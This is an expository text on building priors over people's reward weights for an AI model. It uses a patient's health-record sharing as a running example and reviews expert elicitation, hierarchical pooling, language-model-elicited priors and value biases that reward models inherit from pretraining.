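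### Why so few people use formal elicitation

In *Prior knowledge elicitation*, Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) give three reasons why even committed Bayesian statisticians rarely use formal elicitation. First, no accurate and efficient method works for every model. Second, the existing tools are separate from the software in which people build their models, and testing them requires researchers to recruit highly skilled people and follow a modelling process that can take weeks or months. Third, the field lacks well-known successes that would attract researchers and money, partly because scientists have long been wary of subjective priors. Mikkola and colleagues acknowledge that some of this rests on their own experience with users of statistical software.

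Because the full procedure takes a lot of time, O'Hagan suggests reserving it for the few quantities that matter. A rough prior is good enough when the data will be strong. Ana's designer could choose the prior for w in five minutes and use the panel's day for v.

Mikkola and colleagues raise another obstacle that selectivity doesn't remove. Many parameters in the social sciences have a meaning only within their own model, unlike the mass of a star, which means the same thing in any model. Reward weights have this problem too, because the meaning of "v = 20" depends on the units of exposure and benefit, and what it implies about behaviour depends on β. A nurse with thirty years of experience has never observed a v, but she has seen many patients decide whether to sign a consent form, and the designer may learn more by asking her about those decisions.

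## Turning judgements about choices into a prior over weights

If Ana's designer measured benefits in units a tenth as large, every v would be ten times as big and β a tenth as big, but patients would behave as before. A nurse's estimate of how many patients would refuse a particular offer doesn't depend on the units. Statisticians call it predictive elicitation when they ask experts about observable outcomes and work back to a prior, and structural elicitation when they ask about the parameters themselves.

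Most of the literature favours asking about observables rather than parameters. The review by Mikkola and colleagues cites an early group of researchers who reported that even experienced observers struggle with questions about parameters, though later researchers make an exception for economists, who are used to thinking in those terms. The review also found 27 predictive methods that worked only with a particular kind of model and one that worked with any model.

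### Fitting a prior to an expert's predictions

That one general method comes from *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* (2020). The expert gives probabilities for ranges of outcomes, and the analyst treats them as noisy readings of her beliefs and finds the prior that makes them most probable. Bockting and Bürkner built elicito to run many such methods in one program. For reward weights, the procedure would be:

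1. Write down the choice model and a family of priors with unknown settings λ. For Ana, let v be 1 or 20 and β be 1, so that λ is just p, the probability that v = 20.
2. Choose the target questions, such as "What share of patients would accept this offer?"
3. Record the expert's answers.
4. Pick a starting value of λ, draw imaginary people from that prior, simulate their choices and calculate the answers they imply. This is a prior predictive check, run as part of a search.
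5. Measure the mismatch.
6. Change λ in the direction that reduces the mismatch fastest, and repeat steps 4 and 5 until it stops falling.
7. Start again from other values of λ and show the expert all the priors that result.

The mismatch in step 5 is a weighted sum over the questions:

L(λ) = Σ wₘ × Dₘ(tₘ(λ), t̂ₘ)

Here t̂ₘ is the expert's answer to question m, tₘ(λ) is the answer the prior implies, Dₘ measures the distance between them, and wₘ is the question's importance.

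Suppose a nurse says that 66% of patients would accept one unit of health-record exposure in return for a benefit of 2, and 90% would accept it for a benefit of 10. A starting value of p = 0.05 implies 69.5% and 95%, both too high. Raising p lowers both percentages, and at p = 0.10 the prior matches her answers almost exactly. The mean of v is then 2.90, so the assistant refuses to share Ana's records.

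The designer could do this by hand with one unknown, but many weights require software. In step 6, the software must calculate how the simulated answers change when λ changes slightly, which is difficult because a simulated choice jumps straight from "refuse" to "accept". Bockting and Bürkner's program therefore replaces each yes-or-no choice with a smooth approximation.

### What the method recovered in simulations

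Researchers have mostly tested this approach on artificial experts. They pick a "true" prior, calculate the answers that someone with those beliefs would give, and check whether the method recovers the prior from those answers. Bockting, Radev and Bürkner (2024), in *Simulation-based prior knowledge elicitation for parametric Bayesian models*, did this for four models. In one, which resembles Ana's, the probability that a patient dies within five years of breast cancer surgery is a logistic function of the number of affected lymph nodes. The artificial expert gave quartiles for the number of deaths among 100 patients at each of seven node counts, and the method recovered all four settings of the prior almost perfectly. But the researchers had deliberately chosen questions informative enough to identify the prior, so the result shows that the fitting works once someone has found good questions.

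The same three researchers then replaced the standard families with a normalizing flow, a neural network that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one (Bockting, Radev and Bürkner, 2024, *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows*). They ran each test 30 times from different random starts. In a logistic model, all the runs produced nearly the same prior. In a regression comparing three groups, the runs reproduced the expert's answers well, but their priors for the differences between groups varied. Similarly, five runs of an example in elicito's documentation produced priors with similar centres but different widths. For a weight like v, whose distribution has a long upper tail, the width strongly affects the mean.

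When several priors remain after the expert's review, Bockting and colleagues suggest either choosing one or averaging them, with more weight on those that fit better. Averaging is risky for Ana. If one prior gives v a mean of 2.90 and another gives 1.38, and both fit equally well, their average is 2.14 and the assistant refuses. If three of every four runs had found the second prior, the average would be 1.76 and the assistant would share. The number of runs that find each prior depends on where the program starts its search, which is unrelated to patients.

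The flexible version also needed the correlations between the parameters. The artificial expert supplied them exactly, but Bockting and colleagues acknowledge that few real experts could.

### Choosing questions that reveal rare, strong values

Suppose the designer wants to know whether p is 0.02 or 0.10. The difference matters, because the mean of v is 1.38 in one case and 2.90 in the other. An obvious question is how many patients would accept the offer Ana has just received, with benefit 2. The two priors predict 72% and 66%. A nurse could easily be wrong by six percentage points, and even a perfect answer of 66% would leave several explanations open:

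| Prior and choice model | Accept benefit 2 | Accept benefit 10 | Refuse five offers of benefit 2 in a row | Mean of v | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% have v = 20, β = 1 | 72% | 98% | 2% | 1.38 | share |
| 10% have v = 20, β = 1 | 66% | 90% | 10% | 2.90 | refuse |
| 2% have v = 20, β = 0.71 | 66% | 98% | 2% | 1.38 | share |
| 10% have v = 8, β = 1 | 66% | 99% | 10% | 1.70 | share |

In the third row, the worried minority is as small as in the first, but people choose a little more randomly. In the fourth, the minority is as large as in the second but less worried. Both rows give 66%, the same as the second. More random choices can have the same effect on this percentage as a larger minority because most people who refuse a benefit of 2 have v = 1 and refuse by chance. Even when p is 0.10, people with v = 20 make up only 29% of the refusals.

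At a benefit of 10, someone with v = 1 refuses about once in 8,000 offers, so over 99% of refusals come from people with v = 20. Predicted refusals are 2% in one case and 10% in the other, and they barely change if choices are noisier. The designer can ask for counts instead of percentages, such as whether about 10 or about 50 of 500 patients would refuse. The offer also has to be concrete. A nurse can't picture "a benefit of 10" any more easily than v, but if one unit is worth £10, she can picture a £100 voucher.

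Questions about repeated offers also help, by reducing the effect of chance. Mikkola and colleagues note that in predictive elicitation generally, the expert's answer mixes variation in the parameters with randomness in the outcomes. One remedy in their review is to ask about an average over many outcomes, in which the randomness mostly cancels. For Ana, the designer could ask how many patients would refuse five separate offers of benefit 2. Someone with v = 1 would refuse all five about once in 700 cases, and someone with v = 20 nearly always would. The designer can therefore learn the size of the worried minority even with ordinary stakes, but not how worried they are, since people with v = 8 would also refuse all five.

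The mean of v suggests which benefits to ask about. Under noisy rationality, a person refuses one unit of exposure when v plus some random noise is greater than the benefit b, and the noise averages zero. The mean can therefore be calculated from acceptance and refusal rates:

E[v] = ∫₀^∞ P(refuse b) db − ∫₋∞^0 P(accept b) db

The first term is the area under the refusal curve for positive benefits. The second corrects for people who would accept by chance even if the offer left them worse off. For the designer's original prior, with p = 0.05, the terms are 2.25 and 0.30, and their difference is 1.95, as before. The designer doesn't need to know β to use the formula. Ordinary questions are inadequate because benefits above 5 contribute 0.77 of the total, although only about one person in twenty refuses them.

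The designer should therefore ask about a series of benefits, such as 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, continuing until the expert thinks nobody would refuse. An error of one percentage point in every answer for benefits between 5 and 20 changes the mean by 0.15. So careful answers can distinguish a mean of 1.38 from one of 2.90, but no expert is accurate enough to distinguish 1.95 from 2.00.

The designer can test a list of questions before interviewing anyone. Bockting and colleagues recommend changing one setting of the prior at a time and checking which simulated answers change. If none do, the designer can't learn that setting from those questions. For example, changing the minority's v from 20 to 8 leaves the answer about a benefit of 2 at 66%. Ana's designer should vary β as well, because a question is also unhelpful when two settings change its answer in the same way. The designer can then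 invent an expert with a known prior and check whether fitting to that expert's answers recovers it.

The designer can also choose each question based on the previous answers. *Probabilistic elicitation of expert knowledge through assessment of computer simulations* (2020) cites several precedents for this. Mikkola and colleagues suggest picking the question expected to give the most information about the parameters. For an assistant that has to act, it is better to pick the question most likely to change the decision. The designer could learn a lot about β from another question about a benefit of 2 without the answer affecting what happens to Ana's records.

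High-stakes questions have drawbacks. The nurse has probably never seen a company offer £100 for a medical file, so she has to guess, and a large offer may itself make patients suspicious. *Eliciting Informative Priors by Modelling Expert Decision Making* (2023) warns that experts may also answer less accurately when their decisions have no real consequences, and proposes inferring the prior from decisions they have already made at work. A hospital's privacy officer, for instance, may have decided many times which companies could approach patients. But her decisions reflect her own values and her employer's rules as well as her beliefs about patients. Separating these is another reward inference problem, with the same blind directions.

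### Learning a prior from comparisons alone

Some experts may find it easier to compare two cases than to estimate a percentage. *Preferential Normalizing Flows* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2024) presents a method that uses only comparisons. The expert sees two or more possible values of the unknown quantities and either picks the one she finds most probable or ranks them all. "Preferential" here refers to what she finds more probable, not what she likes.

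The method assumes that the respondent compares the log probabilities of the cases she is shown, with some random error. The cases she picks cluster where her belief is strongest, but they are more spread out than her belief because she makes mistakes and sees only a few options at a time. The method therefore fits a normalizing flow to her answers and puts extra probability on the cases she picked.

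With rankings of five cases, the method came closer to the true distribution in all six tests than a method that assumed independent Gaussians. The error was the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Pairs were much less informative than rankings of five. On a crescent-shaped distribution with two unknowns, the error after 100 questions was 0.70 with pairs and 0.17 with rankings of five.

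A year later, Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out exactly how the winners relate to the belief. If the cases shown to the expert are spread evenly, then

∇ log p(x) = τ(x) × ∇ log p_w(x)

where p is the expert's belief, p_w is the distribution of winners, and ∇ denotes the slope. The two slopes point the same way everywhere, but the correction factor τ varies from place to place, while the earlier work had treated it as constant. With 1,000 comparisons per unknown, the new method reduced the error on a crescent from 1.37 to 0.37. For a Gaussian with 16 unknowns, it only went from 5.50 to 5.00.

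Few people would answer 2,000 questions to set a prior on two weights. Mikkola and colleagues show that a few hundred comparisons can be enough for simple problems, but they don't guarantee reliable results with fewer than about 100 comparisons per unknown. Sharp estimates also become nearly impossible when the cases shown cover a much wider range than the expert's belief. Both studies used simulated experts and a language model, so nobody yet knows how well the methods work with people.

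Noise is a deeper problem for Ana. An expert who never makes mistakes will always say that v = 1 is more common than v = 20, whether she thinks p is 0.02 or 0.10. Only her errors show how much more common she thinks v = 1 is, and interpreting them requires knowing how error-prone she is. The 2025 method divides the difference in log-probability by a noise level s. With s = 1, an expert who believes p = 0.02 picks v = 20 in 2% of comparisons. With s = 2, she picks it in 12.5%. A designer who assumed s = 1 when it was 2 would conclude that p is 0.125 and the mean of v is 3.38, and the assistant would refuse even though the expert's belief supports sharing.

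Comparing the unknown with an event of known probability mostly avoids this. Mikkola and colleagues' review mentions gambles as an aid for experts who are uncomfortable with probabilities. The assistant should refuse if p is above 1/19, so the designer could describe a patient with v = 20 and ask her whether the next patient is more likely to be like this than a single draw from a bag of 19 balls is to produce the only red one. Her answer bears directly on the decision, but it will be unreliable if her p is close to 1/19.

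Comparisons may be most useful for finding out how weights are related, something people are bad at estimating numerically. The designer could describe two patients who would both turn down £150 for their medical records, one relaxed about home cameras and the other strongly opposed, and ask which is more common. The answer would help the designer decide whether Ana's camera choices should change the estimate of v at all.

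### Checking the fitted prior

A prior can match every answer an expert gives and still misrepresent the expert's beliefs. Mikkola and colleagues recommend asking more questions than fitting the prior requires, because the extra answers expose inconsistencies.

Rephrasing a question shows how stable the answers are. If the nurse says that 90% of patients would accept a £100 voucher, and later that 25 out of 500 would refuse it, she has given refusal rates of 10% and 5%. The designer should fit the prior to each answer. Here the two fits give p of about 0.10 and 0.05, and the assistant acts differently under each, so the nurse needs to reconsider the question.

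The designer can test the shape of the prior by holding back some questions when fitting it. The prior with p = 0.10 matches the nurse's answers for benefits of 2 and 10, and it predicts 89% acceptance at 6 and 90% at 14. If she says 84% and 95%, she must believe that some patients have values of v between 1 and 20. No value of p can reproduce those answers, so the designer has to change the family of priors.

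The last check is against direct elicitation. Suppose a panel has put the median of v at 1 and its 90th percentile at 5. A lognormal curve through those points predicts that about 4% of patients would refuse a benefit of 10, and a gamma curve predicts about 2%. Both are well below the nurse's 10%. The difference could come from the panel's poor grasp of the tail, the nurse's experience with unusual patients, or the choice model that connects the two kinds of answer. Agreement would be reassuring but not conclusive, especially if the same people had answered both sets of questions.

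### When the choice model is wrong

A prior fitted to predicted choices inherits any error in the choice model. Questions about rare, strong values are especially vulnerable, because rare mistakes can lead to the same choices. Suppose only 2% of patients have v = 20, but another 5% refuse every offer without reading it. A well-informed nurse would say that 7% refuse a benefit of 10. The fit would give p = 0.07 and a mean of 2.33, and the assistant would refuse offers on behalf of people who hadn't read the earlier offers. Asking about five offers in a row wouldn't help, because the patients who don't read them would refuse all five.

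As a control, the designer can ask how many patients would refuse the same £100 if it involved no exposure at all. Under the choice model, almost nobody should refuse, so an answer of 5% must reflect something other than v. Excluding those patients brings p back to 0.02. This question can't identify patients who read the offer but misjudge the risk, since they refuse only when their records are involved.

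Statisticians disagree about whether elicitation should depend on the likelihood. Some argue that a prior records what someone believes before seeing the data, so it shouldn't change when the analyst picks a different model for those data. Andrew Gelman and colleagues argue that the likelihood partly determines which parameter values are reasonable. Mikkola and colleagues agree with Gelman's group but describe the question as unsettled.

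Reward weights support both positions. The designer can't interpret v = 20 without β, so some dependence on the choice model is unavoidable. But fitting the prior through the choice model can also hide that model's errors. Suppose 2% of patients have v = 20 and the true β is 0.71. An expert correctly predicts that 66% will accept a benefit of 2, and the designer, assuming β = 1, infers that p is 0.10. The errors in β and p cancel, so the model still predicts the correct acceptance rate for that offer. This may be good enough for forecasting such choices, but the assistant acts on the mean of v, which is now 2.90 instead of 1.38.

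The designer should therefore record the choice model as part of the prior, and refit the prior whenever the choice model changes. It is also worth fitting the prior with two or three plausible values of β from the start. If the decision depends on which value is used, the designer should next ask the expert about a case where the fitted priors give different answers, such as the benefit of 10.

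## Taking a prior from past data or a pretrained model

Organising a panel of experts takes weeks, while other patients' choices may already be in a log and a language model can produce an answer in seconds. Some designers train a reward model without specifying a prior, in which case the network they start from partly serves as a prior. Each of these sources can supply a number for v, but each can also mislead in ways that a table of probabilities doesn't show.

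### Learning the population from other people

Ana has never made a choice about her health records, but other patients have. A hierarchical model uses their choices to estimate how values vary across the population, then uses that population as the prior for Ana. Write ψ for a possible distribution of reward weights in the population. The designer starts from a distribution over ψ, called a hyperprior, and updates it on everybody else's choices:

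P(θ for a new person | others' choices) = Σ P(θ | ψ) × P(ψ | others' choices)

Suppose v is 1 or 20 and the designer doesn't know p, the share of patients with v = 20. The designer chooses a Beta hyperprior on p equivalent to having seen 20 imaginary patients, one of whom has v = 20. The designer then uses a log of how 100 real patients responded to an offer with benefit 10, which almost everyone with v = 1 accepts and almost everyone with v = 20 refuses. If five patients refused, the estimate of p is (1 + 5)/(20 + 100) = 0.05, the mean of v is 1.95 and the assistant shares Ana's records. If six refused, the estimate is 0.058, the mean is 2.11 and the assistant doesn't share them.

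The designer can also use the log to estimate how w and v are correlated, if the same patients received camera offers. But the log is evidence about Ana only if the designer has no reason to think she differs from the patients in it.

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) presents such a model for demonstrations. Each demonstrator has a separate reward function and a separate β, and the observer learns how both vary. The rewards come from a Dirichlet distribution, which makes them positive and sum to 1, so β alone expresses how consistently a demonstrator pursues them. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found β awkward to justify, so they also offered a version with a prior on how far the demonstrated behaviour falls short of the best possible.

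They tested the first version on simulated demonstrators who each had a different reward function and gave one demonstration of 50 steps. With 20 demonstrators, the hierarchical model led to better policies than a model that assumed everyone shared one reward function, and its advantage grew with more demonstrators. However, they had drawn the simulated rewards from a hierarchical model of the same form. The experiment therefore shows that pooling helps when the designer's assumptions about the population are right, and those assumptions may not hold for real patients.

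### Unusual people and the majority

A prior learned from a population pulls every estimate towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. Suppose a log puts v at 1.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and the designer fits a Gaussian to it. Another user, Carla, has a diagnosis she has told nobody about, and her v is 8. The assistant asks her several times what benefit she would want for one unit of exposure, and treats each answer as her true v plus an error with standard deviation 2. After n answers with average ȳ, the posterior mean is

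(m/τ² + nȳ/s²) / (1/τ² + n/s²)

where m and τ are the population's mean and standard deviation, and s is the standard deviation of the error. If Carla's answers average 8, the estimates are:

| Answers from Carla | Estimate of v if τ = 1 | Estimate of v if τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 4.75 | 7.35 |
| 16 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

With τ = 1, an assistant that receives an offer with benefit 5 after her fourth answer will share her records, leaving her 3 worse off. With τ = 3, it would have refused the offer after one answer.

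Shrinkage is still the best policy on average if the Gaussian is correct. After one answer, its average squared error across the population is 0.8, compared with 4 for an assistant that takes each answer at face value. For Carla, however, shrinkage raises the average squared error from 4 to 27. An auditor who looks only at average accuracy will therefore approve a prior that works badly for the people with the most to lose.

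The designer can reduce the damage by allowing for more than one group. Suppose 97% of patients come from the original Gaussian and 3% from another with mean 8 and standard deviation 2. One answer of 8 from Carla then raises the estimate to 6.05. People's judgments are a better guide to such groups than their age or nationality. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, inferred short written "value profiles" from people's ratings and grouped the raters by profile. These groups predicted ratings far better than the same number of demographic groups. The profiles, which an auditor can read, kept over 70% of the predictive information in the ratings.

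None of this helps if people like Carla are missing from the log, perhaps because they left the service after a bad first experience. Logs also mix users' decisions with the assistant's. Suppose the assistant shares records automatically for 90 patients and asks ten others, one of whom refuses. A designer who counts every line of the log gets a refusal rate of 1% and a mean v of 1.19. Among the patients who were asked, the refusal rate is 10%, which gives a mean of 2.90.

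### Priors over goals from recorded work

Recent systems use the same idea on a much larger scale. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft without being told which house they want. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, far too many to assign probabilities by hand, so the researchers drew goals from houses that participants in an earlier study had built when asked to build any house they liked. A neural network learned from these examples to predict which block belongs in each position, given what the user has done so far.

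The prior here is a collection of examples, and its assumptions come from decisions about what to include. The researchers' grid could hold houses of at most 9 × 8 × 8 blocks, so they scaled down larger houses up to twice that size. The network also tended to fit the houses it had seen most recently, so they added a penalty to stop its predictions from drifting.

In a study with 16 people, participants needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. But the researchers assigned each participant a house to build from a held-out part of the same collection. The study therefore shows that the assistant can infer a goal when the prior is right, but it did not test how the assistant would treat somebody who wanted to build something else, such as a bridge.

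The model of human behaviour combined a planning algorithm with a much smaller data set, 18 recorded sessions by five people. An auditor should ask about both data sets.

### Asking a language model to be the expert

A language model's training data contains far more about patients than any log does. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) describes the problem and the statistical model to a language model, then asks it for the settings of each prior. *AutoElicit* (2024) prompts the language model to answer as a domain expert, and reports more accurate predictions when labelled examples are scarce.

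The gain can be small. *OpenEstimate* (2025) tested six frontier models and found that their priors were worth about five observations. If one patient in twenty has v = 20, a sample of five patients will include no such patient 77% of the time.

Language models are also badly overconfident about population statistics. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models were more accurate, but more reasoning effort did not consistently help. On an American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18% when the true median was 40%.

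Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals with conformal prediction. On questions with known answers, they divided each error by the width of the stated interval and found the ratio that about 95% of cases fall below. They used this ratio to widen the other intervals, and coverage came close to 95% in most cases. Suppose a model puts the share of patients with v = 20 at 3%, with an interval from 2% to 4%, and the ratio is 2.5. The corrected interval is 3% plus or minus 5 points. It includes 1/19, so the assistant can't use it to decide whether to share. The correction also assumes that the new question is like those used for calibration, and questions with known answers are hardest to find for values that people rarely reveal.

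*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) is the most thorough audit of such priors so far. It compares priors on regression coefficients from Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with standard priors centred at zero. One data set contained New York house sales from May and June 2026, which neither model could have memorised. With 20 sales to learn from, the language model's prior cut the prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best standard prior, but the advantage was gone with 100 sales. In a wider test on 18 problems chosen by a fixed rule, priors from the smaller model clearly helped on six, by 1.7% to 7.4%, and hurt on four, by 8.8% to 57%.

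Their results concern ordinary regression, so using them for reward weights means carrying them over. Three of their findings look important for v:

- The language models tended to report how a feature relates to the outcome on its own, when the question was about its effect with the other features held fixed. A reward weight is an effect of the latter kind. If companies that want health records usually want camera footage too, a model may report people's reluctance about the whole bundle. In Ana's case that would put v at 1.95 + 0.85 = 2.80, and the assistant would refuse.
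- On three problems from physics and economics, where the prompt did not give the formula, the smaller model got the sign of every relevant coefficient right but was often wrong about its size. Nobody needs help with the sign of v.
- When Zou and Liu kept the feature names and shuffled the descriptions, the prior barely changed on 17 of 28 problems. If an app labelled step counts "health records", a language model might well answer about medical files.

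Zou and Liu also offer two remedies. One takes only the centre of the prior from the language model and uses the data to set the prior's width. This cut the harm from a badly wrong prior about four-fold in their main test. The other mixes the language model's prior with a standard one and shifts weight to whichever predicts the data better. Both remedies need data that contain information about the coefficient. Ana's choices contain none about v, so neither remedy would change the language model's answer.

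### Counting the same evidence twice

Zou and Liu found that the average of 20 answers from a language model was no more accurate than a single answer. The errors had correlations between 0.92 and 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings of the question and models from different companies.

Suppose each of 20 answers gives a mean of 1.5 for v, with a standard deviation of 1. A designer who treats the answers as independent gets a standard deviation of 1/√20 ≈ 0.22 and concludes that the true mean has a 1% chance of being above 2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, the 20 answers carry only as much information as 1.05 independent ones, so the standard deviation is 0.98 and the chance is 30%.

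*LLM-Prior* (2025) proposes combining priors from several language-model agents, each with its own documents. The different documents provide some separate evidence, but multiplying the agents' priors together counts what they all learned in training once for each agent. Zou and Liu prove that if the agents' errors share a fixed bias, adding agents makes the combined prior more certain of the wrong answer.

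Double counting can also happen when the same data is used to form the prior and then to update it. Suppose a published survey of 100 patients found three who would refuse a benefit of 10. A language model trained on that survey gives the designer a prior equivalent to 100 patients, three of them with v = 20. The designer then updates this prior on the same survey. The estimate of p stays at 0.03, which hides the error, but it is now weighted as if it came from 200 patients. Suppose 50 new patients arrive and six refuse. The correct estimate is then 9/150 = 0.06, and the assistant should refuse to share, but the double-counted estimate is 12/250 = 0.048, so the assistant shares.

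An auditor can rarely find out what a language model learned from a given survey, so it is safer to update only on data collected after the model's training ended, as Zou and Liu did with the house sales. As another check, they asked again with the feature names replaced by "feature 1" and "feature 2". Both models then mostly returned means at or near zero, which showed that the information in their priors came from the names.

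Language models also describe an average person better than the differences between people. Sorensen found that training models to follow instructions weakens their ability to reproduce individual judgments and the spread of human answers. A designer who asks a chatbot about v needs that spread, because the decision depends on a small minority.

### Letting a language model do the inference

A designer could go further and have the language model watch Ana's choices and infer her values directly. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this on the flight task, comparing three versions of Gemma 2 after up to five rounds of seeing which flight a user picked. The untrained version agreed with an exact Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, as expected by chance. A version trained on users' actual choices agreed 69% of the time, and one trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations 84%.

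Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained simple linear readouts to recover the Bayesian assistant's probabilities for each of the user's preferences from the model's internal activity. The readouts worked best in the middle layers and were more accurate for the version trained on Bayesian recommendations. The researchers could also insert a chosen prior and partly change the recommendations by altering that activity. Such readouts might one day let an auditor read a language model's prior over values, but training them currently requires exact Bayesian probabilities, which a designer who had them could use directly.

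*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested language models from several families and years on two other tasks. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models didn't update accurately by Bayes' rule, and their performance suffered, so it is better to take only the prior from a language model and compute the posterior with ordinary software. *AutoElicit* reports that this often gives smaller errors than putting the data in the prompt, and the designer can inspect the prior before using it.

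Language models can also supply the form of the reward function. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses one to write candidate reward functions as code, keeps those that best explain an expert's demonstrations, and prompts the model to improve them. People can read and test the resulting code. But the search can only find reward functions that the model proposes, so any other function in effect has a prior probability of zero.

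*Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts from a reward function written by a language model and learns a correction from human preferences. For a simulated walking robot, the language model picked the right three quantities (forward speed, upright posture and height) but combined them so that the robot earned reward for not walking. The correction first had to cancel this, and learning was slower than with a crude hand-written rule. Zou and Liu's regressions showed the same pattern, with the models identifying which features mattered but getting wrong how much they mattered. On a different set of tasks in *Residual Reward Models*, the language model's reward function was the best of the three starting points tested.

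A more modest use of a language model is to score how alike situations are. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) used language models to score the similarity of short descriptions of actions, and used the scores as the covariance in a Gaussian process. The learner then had to discover which actions people rated as good. When the similarities were closer to human ones, it took fewer harmful actions while learning and predicted ratings of new actions better. The paper's analysis of a simplified case suggests that errors in the similarity between familiar and new actions hurt performance more than errors among the familiar ones. For Ana, the similarity that matters most is between camera offers and health-record offers, about which her own choices give no information.

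### The unstated prior in a reward model

Developers usually build a reward model by further training a pretrained language model on human preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked whether the pretrained model still influences the reward model after this training.

Their main tool is exhaustive token search. A token is a word or part of a word, and every language model has a fixed vocabulary of them. The method works as follows:

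1. Choose a question with a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
2. Give the reward model every token in its vocabulary as the answer, one at a time, and record the scores.
3. Sort the tokens by score. The top of the list is the best possible one-token answer according to that reward model, with no sampling involved.
4. Look up the tokens in a dictionary that experts have coded for values, and compare how highly each category ranks.
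5. Ask the opposite question, about the worst thing ever. If the difference concerns values, the ranking of the categories should reverse.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers compared two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preferences. Among answers to what the greatest thing ever is, the model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

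Christian and colleagues tested this on ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To save computation, they scored only words from two dictionaries. One covers agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "ability") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends").

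On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. On the negative questions, both differences reversed. The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists consider medium. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random ranking from the group that ranked the words higher would be above one from the other group about 61% of the time.

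These differences are relative, because both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The other dictionary covers five moral themes and gave less consistent results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But only the care difference reversed on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models ranked the words higher whether the question was about the best thing or the worst, which suggests that these differences reflect the words themselves more than what they stand for.

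This comparison alone can't show that the starting model is responsible, because the ten models also differ in other ways. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion, and several of the ten share a developer.

### Comparing two starting models

To trace the difference to its source, Christian and colleagues compared the language models themselves. They used a formula from reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the starting model. The best policy under that penalty is

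tuned probability ∝ starting probability × exp(β × reward)

with β here setting how strongly the reward counts against the penalty. Taking logarithms shows that the reward equals log(tuned/starting), up to a scale and a constant. One can therefore take any two language models, pretend that one is a tuned version of the other, and compute the reward that would have produced the change.

The raw ratio has a practical flaw. If a token has probability 10⁻¹² in one model and 10⁻⁹ in the other, its log-ratio is 6.9, although neither model would ever produce it. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the ratio by the average probability:

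score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The junk token's score is now almost zero. A word that goes from 0.05 to 0.40 has a smaller log-ratio, 2.08, but a score of 0.47.

To validate the score, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and checked which of eight scores recovered them. The weighted log-ratio found all ten when the question format matched the training, and was one of the two best scores when it differed. They then compared every available size of Gemma 2 with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 pairs, "Freedom" scored further toward Llama than "Love" did, and the gap mostly widened in larger models. The difference in agency and communion words also appeared in small versions of both models before instruction training.

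An auditor deciding between two starting models can run this comparison before collecting any preferences. But neither tool gives a number for v. If "privacy" ranks twelfth for one reward model and fortieth for another, the two models may well treat Ana's records differently, but no formula converts those ranks into a benefit she would accept.

### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models, starting from small versions of Llama (3 billion parameters) and Gemma (2 billion) and keeping the data and settings the same. They used two separate preference datasets.

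| Training data | Starting models | Gap in agency and communion |
|---|---|---|
| 77,000 pairs | Llama, Gemma | Narrowed early, then stabilised about a third of the way through without closing |
| 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection | Llama, Gemma | Smaller with more data, and largely gone only at roughly 100,000 pairs |
| Same collections | Qwen compared with Llama and Gemma | Still open after 100,000 pairs |
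| Over 630,000 pairs, trained by other researchers | Llama, Gemma | Still large |

The first two rows are much stronger evidence than the comparison of the ten published models, because only the starting model differed. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion even more than Gemma did. In the run with 77,000 pairs, Qwen's gap with the others didn't narrow and may have widened.

The last row needs more caution because its reward models came from another group, which used a method designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues suggest that this method could also preserve the starting model's biases, but say that finding out would take more targeted experiments. The last row therefore doesn't show that 630,000 pairs are never enough.

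They also list other limits. They tested only two dimensions of value in training, and correcting many at once may take more data. One-word answers cover a narrow range of questions, although the earlier study found similar patterns in longer answers. Comparing models with different vocabularies takes care. They haven't worked out how the amount of data needed grows with model size, and the models they trained are tiny by current standards.

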